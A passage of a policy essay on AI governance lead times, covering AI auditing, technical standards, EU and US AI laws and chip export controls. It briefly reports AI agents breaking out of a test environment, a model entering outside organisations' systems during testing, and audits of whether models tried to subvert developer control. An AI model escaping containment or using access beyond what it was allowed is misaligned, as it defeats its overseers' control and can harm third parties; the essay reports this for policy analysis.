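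Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to start auditing without agreed tests. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that no model has tried to subvert its developers' control while staff were using it internally. Evaluators can search records for counterexamples, so this claim is far easier to check than a general assurance that a model is safe. The method is probably the best available for the next year or two. But a company can choose claims it expects to hold up, so a legislature would eventually have to say which claims every developer must make.

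Trained people are scarce too. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a research group, but the American audit inspectorate spends close to $400 million a year just to check the work of other auditors. INPO solved its staffing problem by borrowing experts from other plants, which was easy because most utilities then served separate regions and had few secrets to protect. AI companies compete for the same customers. Anthropic redacts METR's evidence to keep competitors from learning from it, so it would hardly let OpenAI's engineers inspect a training run. Governments could pay for training, or authorise private evaluators and inspect them, which Amodei offered in June as an alternative to a government agency. The second option resembles the American audit system, and a board to inspect the evaluators could probably be running within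 two years. It would still need evaluators to inspect, and many of the best candidates now work for the companies they would audit.

Andersen had 85,000 employees worldwide before the Enron scandal. By the time a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, most of its foreign practices had left for rivals, and it gave up auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The surviving auditors learned that a failed audit could destroy them. An AI evaluator that wrongly clears a model would lose its reputation, but perhaps little else.

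Legislators could also copy the nuclear operators' shared liability. Five frontier developers could raise the same $15 billion if each promised $3 billion toward the cost of an accident at any of the five. The pool would not cover the worst cases. Amodei fears that a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But each company could lose $3 billion if a rival had an accident, so it would have a reason to want inspectors inside its rivals with real access.

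## Technical standards: encryption, workplace safety and European AI rules

A law can require AI systems to be accurate and secure, but inspectors can enforce little until someone specifies how accurate and secure the systems must be and how to measure both. A technical standard is a document that does this. For example, a building law may require stairs to be strong enough, while the standard gives the weight they must carry and the way to test them. Government agencies write some standards, but private standards bodies write many more, through committees of engineers whose employers usually pay for their time.

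Legislators leave technical details to standards committees because engineers understand them better and can revise them without a new vote in parliament. But putting the law into practice then has to wait until the committee publishes its standard. Before that, companies that want to comply don't know exactly what to do, and others can argue that the law is too vague. The European Union's rules on high-risk AI have already had this problem, and the Illinois audits due in 2028 may have it too.

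### Eight years to choose new encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers would need far too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Encrypted messages sent today are already at risk, because spies can record them now and read them later if such a computer is built.

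Another mathematician, Michele Mosca, turned this into a simple test. Some secrets are already at risk if

*years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until the machine exists*

A hospital that must protect its records for fifteen years and needs ten years to replace its encryption is too late unless a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is at least 25 years away.

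In December 2016, 22 years after Shor's result, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the world's cryptographers for designs that a quantum computer could not break. They submitted 82, and NIST accepted 69 and published them for anyone to attack. Nobody can prove that such a design is secure, so cryptographers trust one only after many people have tried to break it and failed. NIST narrowed the designs to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, then chose four in July 2022. Turning the first three into exact specifications took two more years, and NIST (2024) published them as final standards on 13 August 2024.

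The later rounds caught flaws that earlier ones had missed. Rainbow, a method for signing documents, was a finalist in 2020, but in early 2022 a researcher broke its weakest version in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE, which NIST had kept as a possible backup, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had stopped in 2020 to save time, it could have made Rainbow a national standard.

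Choosing a standard can take less time when the mathematics is more familiar. NIST ran a similar contest for AES, the cipher that now protects most stored data, and finished it in November 2001, after four years and two months. But it allowed Triple DES, a stopgap version of the cipher that AES replaced, until the end of 2023, so replacing the old method took about five times as long as choosing the new one.

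### Replacing the old encryption

The first users of the new encryption adopted it before the text was final. Apple put a draft version into its messaging service in early 2024, and Google put one into its Chrome browser soon afterwards. Both companies needed only a software update, so the build time was zero by the measure used for treaties. Getting everyone else to switch takes longer.

In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for finishing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. President Trump brought part of this work forward in an order of 22 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how those systems sign data. Other systems have longer. According to MeriTalk, guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to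 remove as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030, but schedules phases of the work through 2035. Defence and intelligence systems follow a separate timetable.

Choosing the new encryption standards took seven years and eight months. If these dates hold, replacing the old encryption will take six to seven years in the most important federal systems and up to eleven in the rest. Replacement overall will therefore take longer than choosing the standards did, but the government can speed it up in the systems it considers most important.

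Several things are slowing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Both ends of a connection have to change, and many organisations don't know where all their encryption is. Federal agencies can use only products that have passed a government test, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that recent staff losses at the agency had made the queue much worse. Some hardware can't be updated. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

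### What AI found in 2026

AI, like human cryptographers, can now find weaknesses in these designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, published in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a later standard on digital signatures. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. If AI can quickly find what two rounds of reviewers missed, NIST could probably shorten its next contest. But the same ability makes it more likely that somebody will break a standard already in use.

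On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's two main new standards. It had shared the work two weeks earlier with several leading cryptographers, whose panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its verdict on the same day as the attack. The attack needs a quantum computer, and the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than anyone had expected. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, raising *n* from 256 to 512 increases the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps, the same change increases the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

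Those figures illustrate growth, and a real attack would take vastly more operations. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises everyone to keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with much less effort.

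Days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to lattices and do not affect the new standards. The companies had told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption. US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but asked industry to upgrade quickly (Otto, 2026). A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

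So far the officials have asked for speed without moving the deadlines of 2030 and 2031, and the rule that new national security purchases must use the new encryption from 1 January 2027 was already in place. But Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, less than three years after NIST published the standards. Few organisations could match them, because they have more engineers, more money and newer systems than most federal agencies. Still, their plans suggest that others could switch much sooner than they expect if they gave it higher priority.

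If NIST had waited for a clear danger, nobody could have started switching in December 2026. It started work because of quantum computers, and the standards turned out to be useful against a threat that hardly anyone had in mind in 2016. However, the preparation has a large gap, because both main standards rely on lattices and the alternative for agreeing on keys is unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026). NIST chose that alternative in March 2025 and expected to need about two years to finish it. CIRG strongly recommends that standards bodies prioritize more designs that use different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

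### Thirty years of workplace standards

Encryption might be an unusual case. A 2012 study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers a larger sample. It examined the 58 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes American rules on workplace hazards. These standards took more than seven years on average from start to final text, with a range of fifteen months to nineteen years.

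The true average is probably longer, because the GAO could time only the standards OSHA had finished. OSHA put a new standard for silica dust on its agenda in 1997 and didn't finish it until 2016.

Officials and outside experts told the GAO that much of the delay came from legal procedure. OSHA has to show that companies in each affected industry can afford a standard and have the technology to meet it, which can mean visiting workplaces to collect data. It also has to consult small businesses and send important rules to the White House for review. If a company sues, the courts expect stronger evidence from OSHA than from most other agencies. In 1989 OSHA tried to save time by setting limits for more than 400 chemicals in a single rule. Three years later an appeals court threw out all the limits because the agency had not justified each one. Staff also had to put half-finished standards aside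 when new leaders or requests from Congress changed the agency's priorities.

Congress can remove most of these obstacles. In November 2000 it passed a law to protect nurses from infected needles. The law spelled out the changes that OSHA had to make to an existing standard and exempted them from the usual procedure. OSHA published the changes ten weeks later. Hospitals could already buy safer needles and California already required them, so Congress knew what to require.

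NIST and OSHA took about the same time for different reasons. NIST's contest was long because cryptographers needed years to find the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE, while OSHA spent much of its time preparing to defend its rules in court. A legislature that needed AI standards quickly could waive some of the legal procedure, as Congress did for needles, but companies would then have less protection against a badly made rule. The legislature would still have to wait for the research. AI auditors still lack a settled test for models that might escape control, and Congress could not have written one in 2026 even if it had waived every procedure.

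### Europe's missing AI standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers can follow a harmonised standard, which is written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal. A system that meets the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may prove compliance another way, but few want to be the first to try.

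In May 2023, over a year before the act became law, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the law's timetable, records that they missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Their national delegations had long experience with products such as lifts and toys, but under the act they also had to deal with risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, for which engineers had few established tests. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to skip the usual final vote on drafts that had already passed a public consultation. A year later they had published one harmonised standard, on how a provider should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

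In mid-2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It gave the missing standards as one of its reasons. The act allowed the Commission to write substitute specifications that carry the same presumption of conformity if standards were late, but lawmakers still chose to postpone.

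The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. She would have preferred lighter duties. Those who want the duties to apply also have reason to worry, since the first of the new dates is only a year away and most of the standards are still missing. Lawmakers have already postponed the duties once because standards were missing, so they would find it hard to refuse a second delay.

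If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will take effect four years and seven months after the Commission's request. In a five-year takeoff that began with the request, the duties would apply only for the last five months.

A legislature could avoid giving a committee this power over its timetable by writing a simple default rule into the law that would apply from a fixed date unless a standard replaced it. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the standard, because the default would be cruder and probably stricter. Under the European arrangement, companies that disliked the duties benefited from delay.

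### Codes of practice

The high-risk standards do not cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on these models. If it asked in December 2026 and the first standard took as long as the first high-risk one, it would appear in May 2030.

The Commission relies on a code of practice instead. Independent experts started drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. That was ten weeks after the act's deadline, a short delay for this field. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write down how they manage severe risks, test their models and report serious incidents.

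| Text | Work began | Final text | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| First EU standard for high-risk AI | May 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| AES encryption | September 1997 | November 2001 | 4 years 2 months |
| OSHA standards, 1981 to 2010 | Varies | Varies | Over 7 years on average |
| Post-quantum encryption | December 2016 | August 2024 | 7 years 8 months |

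The code was written quickly partly because it left open the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. Each company must decide this for itself and explain its reasoning, but the code sets no common limit for all models. An inspector can therefore check more easily whether a company followed its own plan than whether the plan was good enough.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. According to the European Parliament's note, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so even a company that follows the code faithfully has less protection than one that follows a standard, which makes signing less attractive.

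A code goes through fewer checks as well. Before a European standard takes effect, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether it satisfies the law. The code's drafters could settle disagreements themselves after a few weeks of comments. The longer procedure is not very open either. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency in how the AI standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies also pay many of the engineers who sit on standards committees, so the longer procedure does not necessarily make a standard more independent.

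If drafters began a code and a standard on the first day of a seven-year takeoff and kept to Europe's pace, the code would be ready before the end of year one and the first standard in the middle of year four. For more than two and a half years, inspectors would have only the code, while the models it covered were changing. Its drafters would need to revise it every few months, using what evaluators learned inside the companies. The standards committee could then write the tests that had worked into the standard.

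## AI laws in Europe and the United States

The European code of practice matters to AI companies because the EU's AI Act backs it, and the act took much longer to write than the code. The European Commission published its plans for an AI law in February 2020 and first used the law's powers over the most capable models in the autumn of 2026. California went from its first bill on such models to binding duties in less than two years, but only after legislators dropped most of the provisions AI companies disliked. Whether that compromise was a good one depends on how soon legislators can restore those provisions.

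### The EU's AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people used it for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring software, and leave most others alone. This approach suited systems that did one job but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which could screen job applicants, write code or plan a holiday.

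In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the models underneath such products. That November France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, pushed for voluntary codes instead. Negotiators settled the matter in December after three days of talks. The final text requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, its developer must also look for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

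The negotiators therefore agreed on rules for a new kind of AI about a year after it became famous. They could do so because they only had to add to a bill they were already working on. A separate law would have needed a new Commission proposal, and the original proposal had taken more than two and a half years to reach agreement.

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval in May 2024, and it entered into force that August. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In the meantime, it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*.

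Lawmakers took only eight months to postpone the duties on high-risk uses. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The first of those duties would have begun six days later. The approaching deadline helped the delay pass quickly, because the standards were still missing. The same law bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent. That ban starts in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the law, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the law's adoption. A strict rule can evidently pass quickly if it is narrow and few people want to defend what it forbids.

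### The first use of Europe's powers

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them within ten weeks. In July OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of a test. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models got into the systems of three outside organisations, also during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, among other topics, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

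Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

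The companies may be able to argue that the act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the act extends that far. The question matters for a takeoff because companies would use their best models internally to develop better ones. If the exemption covers that work, the EU has only weak powers over it, despite its strong powers over AI products.

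Staffing is another limit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on safety before the powers took effect. The safety staff can demand documents and access to models, but they have to understand what they receive, and the companies' experts greatly outnumber them.

If a seven-year takeoff had begun with the white paper, the first requests would have gone out about four months before the takeoff ended, and the first duties for high-risk AI systems would start more than nine months after it ended.

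### From veto to law in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first bill on frontier models, on 7 February 2024. In August he weakened it by removing a proposed state agency for frontier models. Bustamante records in a legal newsletter that the state Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and that the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

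The table sets out the main differences, most of which come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | A safety plan, security measures and a way to shut the model down | No duties |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | The developer reports what role outside evaluators played, if any |
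| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the highest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 also left out the requirement that cloud computing companies check who their customers are, and what critics saw as new liability for harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists both among the main complaints about SB 1047.

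California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers can face penalties if they don't follow their plan. The law also protects employees who report such risks. These duties began on 1 January 2026.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether a law should select models by their cost and the number of calculations used to train them, because this could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 hardly changed this approach, since it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same number as in SB 1047. Its lighter duties probably mattered more to Newsom's decision to sign it. He also had political cover by then, because he had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto and could present SB 53 as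 an answer to their report.

Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which would have been particularly useful in a takeoff. The legislature dropped that provision. Under the final law, California's technology department can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them, so even changing a number in a definition takes a new law. By contrast, members of the ozone treaty can tighten a limit without a new round of ratification.

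### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. The bill was stronger than SB 53 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

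Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the text of New York's RAISE Act with that of California's law, almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back a few stricter terms, including a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours and an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. But the changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would make these changes, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

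Illinois used the same model but went further. A Senate committee heard evidence on the state's bill, SB 315, in April 2026, both houses passed it by the end of May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the yearly audits begin in 2028. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and only five legislators voted against it.

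TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards exist. Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the bill, complains that the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could pass with a plan that left its model dangerous. Both problems come from the lack of an agreed standard for what is safe enough.

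Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write separate safety plans for California and Texas, so the three laws work much like a national one.

### Federal action

Some in Washington have put more effort into stopping the state laws than into replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026), and Illinois passed its law the following summer. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the Justice Department would have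 to persuade a court to strike it down. Congress could override the states, but it had not passed its own safety rules for frontier models when Pritzker signed the Illinois law.

The AI companies would prefer a single federal law, and Anthropic published a proposal for one in June 2026. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, bases the approach on aviation, where regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their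 models from theft.

The proposal goes well beyond any of the state laws, even though a company that would have to submit to the tests wrote it. It is weakest against the fourth danger, because a model could help build its successor inside the company before anyone asked permission to release the model. Tests would also have to come before internal use, and companies would find those much harder to accept because they would directly slow research.

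In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Both houses of Congress would have to pass it, and the president, who has called for minimal rules, would have to sign it unless Congress had enough votes to override his veto.

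### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It set up a committee to study the idea in September 2019 and opened talks in April 2022. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, writes that European Commission officials then deliberately slowed the talks because the AI Act was unfinished and they had no mandate from EU governments until November 2022. Serious negotiations began in spring 2023 and took about a year. Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024, and countries began signing it that September.

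Most governments preferred a vague treaty with many members to a strict one with few. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules on public bodies but not on private companies, because Congress had passed no law to regulate them. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a member opted out. The United States prevailed, so each government decides whether and how to apply the treaty's principles to companies. American officials also wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to keep out countries such as China that would not accept such limits, but EU governments insisted on leaving it out. Governments also resisted firm duties on research, so the treaty has much the same gap as the AI Act.

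These concessions have achieved little so far. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU that May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification hardly affects companies, because the EU will apply the convention's principles to them mainly through the AI Act.

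### Whether light laws lead to strong ones

The next table compares the intervals. The rows for the American states end when the first duties take effect, because those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. For California, formal work begins with SB 1047, because SB 53 is a reduced version of that bill.

| Law or treaty | Formal work began | Negotiating time | Build time | Lead time |
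|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | February 2020 | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 5 months | 6 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | February 2020 | 4 years 3 months | 3 years 6 months, if the new date holds | 7 years 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | 1 year 8 months | 3 months | 1 year 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | About 9 months | About 1 year | About 1 year 9 months |
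| Illinois's SB 315, except audits | By April 2026 | About 3 months | 6 months | About 9 months |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2019 | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months so far | Unfinished |

Illinois moved so fast partly because its legislators had two finished laws to copy and because companies that already had to comply with California's law had less reason to fight a similar one.

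Strong duties did not slow SB 1047's passage through California's legislature, although the laws in California and New York seem to show that light laws pass quickly and strong ones slowly. The bill got through both houses in under seven months, but its duties gave opponents a reason to lobby Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. If he had signed it, its yearly audits would have started in January 2026, the same month as SB 53's much lighter duties. The Council of Europe's convention requires less of companies than any of the state laws, but it has been the slowest of all because a treaty needs several governments to ratify it.

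The usual defence of light laws is that they make stronger ones possible. Amodei argues that disclosure produces evidence legislators can use to write precise rules for the worst risks. Illinois is the best example supporting this defence. Nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois required the audits that California had given up, with hardly any votes against. An auditor can check a published safety plan, so California's requirement to write one made the Illinois audits easier to design.

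New York is a counterexample, because Governor Hochul used California's law as a reason to weaken a stronger bill that had already passed. Once one state has a light law that companies accept, a governor who wants to avoid a fight can adopt it and call the matter settled. Disclosure laws also did not supply the evidence that changed Amodei's mind. His main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model his own company built and tested.

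The steps are also slow compared with a takeoff. California's duties to publish and report began in January 2026, and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028. If each further step took another two years, auditors would start in 2030 to judge whether models were safe enough to release, and a government could block a release in 2032. A five-year takeoff that began in 2026 would be over by then. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advanced suddenly.

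The EU's first law set dates for the later steps. It took more than four years to negotiate, but when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in the summer of 2026, the Commission already had an office and the right to demand answers, and the companies were already under a legal duty that they might have broken. The Commission sent its questions about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawmakers can still postpone a step, as they did with the high-risk duties days before they were due, but opponents have to win a vote to do so. In California, each new step needs a vote to pass.

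## Controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the limits took effect two weeks later. By comparison, the Partial Test Ban Treaty took eleven weeks to enter into force, which was quick for a treaty. The department needed neither a treaty nor a new law, because a 2018 act already let it control exports for reasons of national security and exempted such rules from the usual public consultation. But Chinese companies and their suppliers soon found ways around the chip controls, and the government has taken more than a year to deal with most of them.

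### Why so few companies matter

Governments can control compute because so few companies supply it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train AI models. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet light machines to print the smallest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A country that wanted its own supply would have to replace all of these companies. ASML worked on its machines for about two decades before factories could use them in volume.

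The US government can also require a licence to sell advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. TSMC depends on American tools and software, so these rules apply to the chips it makes in Taiwan.

### Four years of rules and reversals

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data a third more slowly. It then made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

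The Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule it published on 17 October 2023. The rule dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted chips by their total processing performance. It also limited performance per unit of chip area, so that companies couldn't split the same processing power across several smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, so it was still useful for running models.

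China could also make its own chips if it could buy the machines, many of which come from the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments reached an understanding with the United States on export restrictions in January 2023, but Japan's restrictions didn't take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese factories used the time to stock up, and China's share of machine sales by the Dutch manufacturer ASML rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

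In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips. About 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained cut off. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied.

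US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and said in July that they could resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than three times the processing performance that the 2023 rule allowed without a licence. Chinese officials had meanwhile begun to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips in favour of domestic ones. A year later Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

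Congress had not voted on any of these controls. Officials could restrict chips within weeks, and their successors could use the same power to lift the restrictions just as quickly, so a company or foreign government that disliked a rule could reasonably wait for the next one.

### The Nvidia scandal

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and newspapers had reported this by March 2023. The Commerce Department acted in November 2026, during a scandal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) recounts. Megaspeed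 denies wrongdoing.

Three days after the resignation, the department released a rule on rented chips. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, since a rule that complex takes more than three days to write and lawyers had expected parts of it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

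The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until January 2027. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

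Smuggling is harder to stop with new rules because it was already illegal. On 3 December, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. He said that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

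On the day of the hearing the committee's chairman agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of checking where advanced chips are.
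- The MATCH Act would restrict more chip-making machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

None of the three bills was law on 5 December. In 2025 Congress dropped a milder measure from the same annual bill after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it. The scandal evidently weakened that opposition. If the bills pass, a later administration will also find them harder to undo than an agency's rule.

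The table shows how long each way around the controls stayed open after it became public.

| Way around the controls | Publicly known | Rule against it in force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections, such as the A800 | November 2022 | November 2023 | 1 year |
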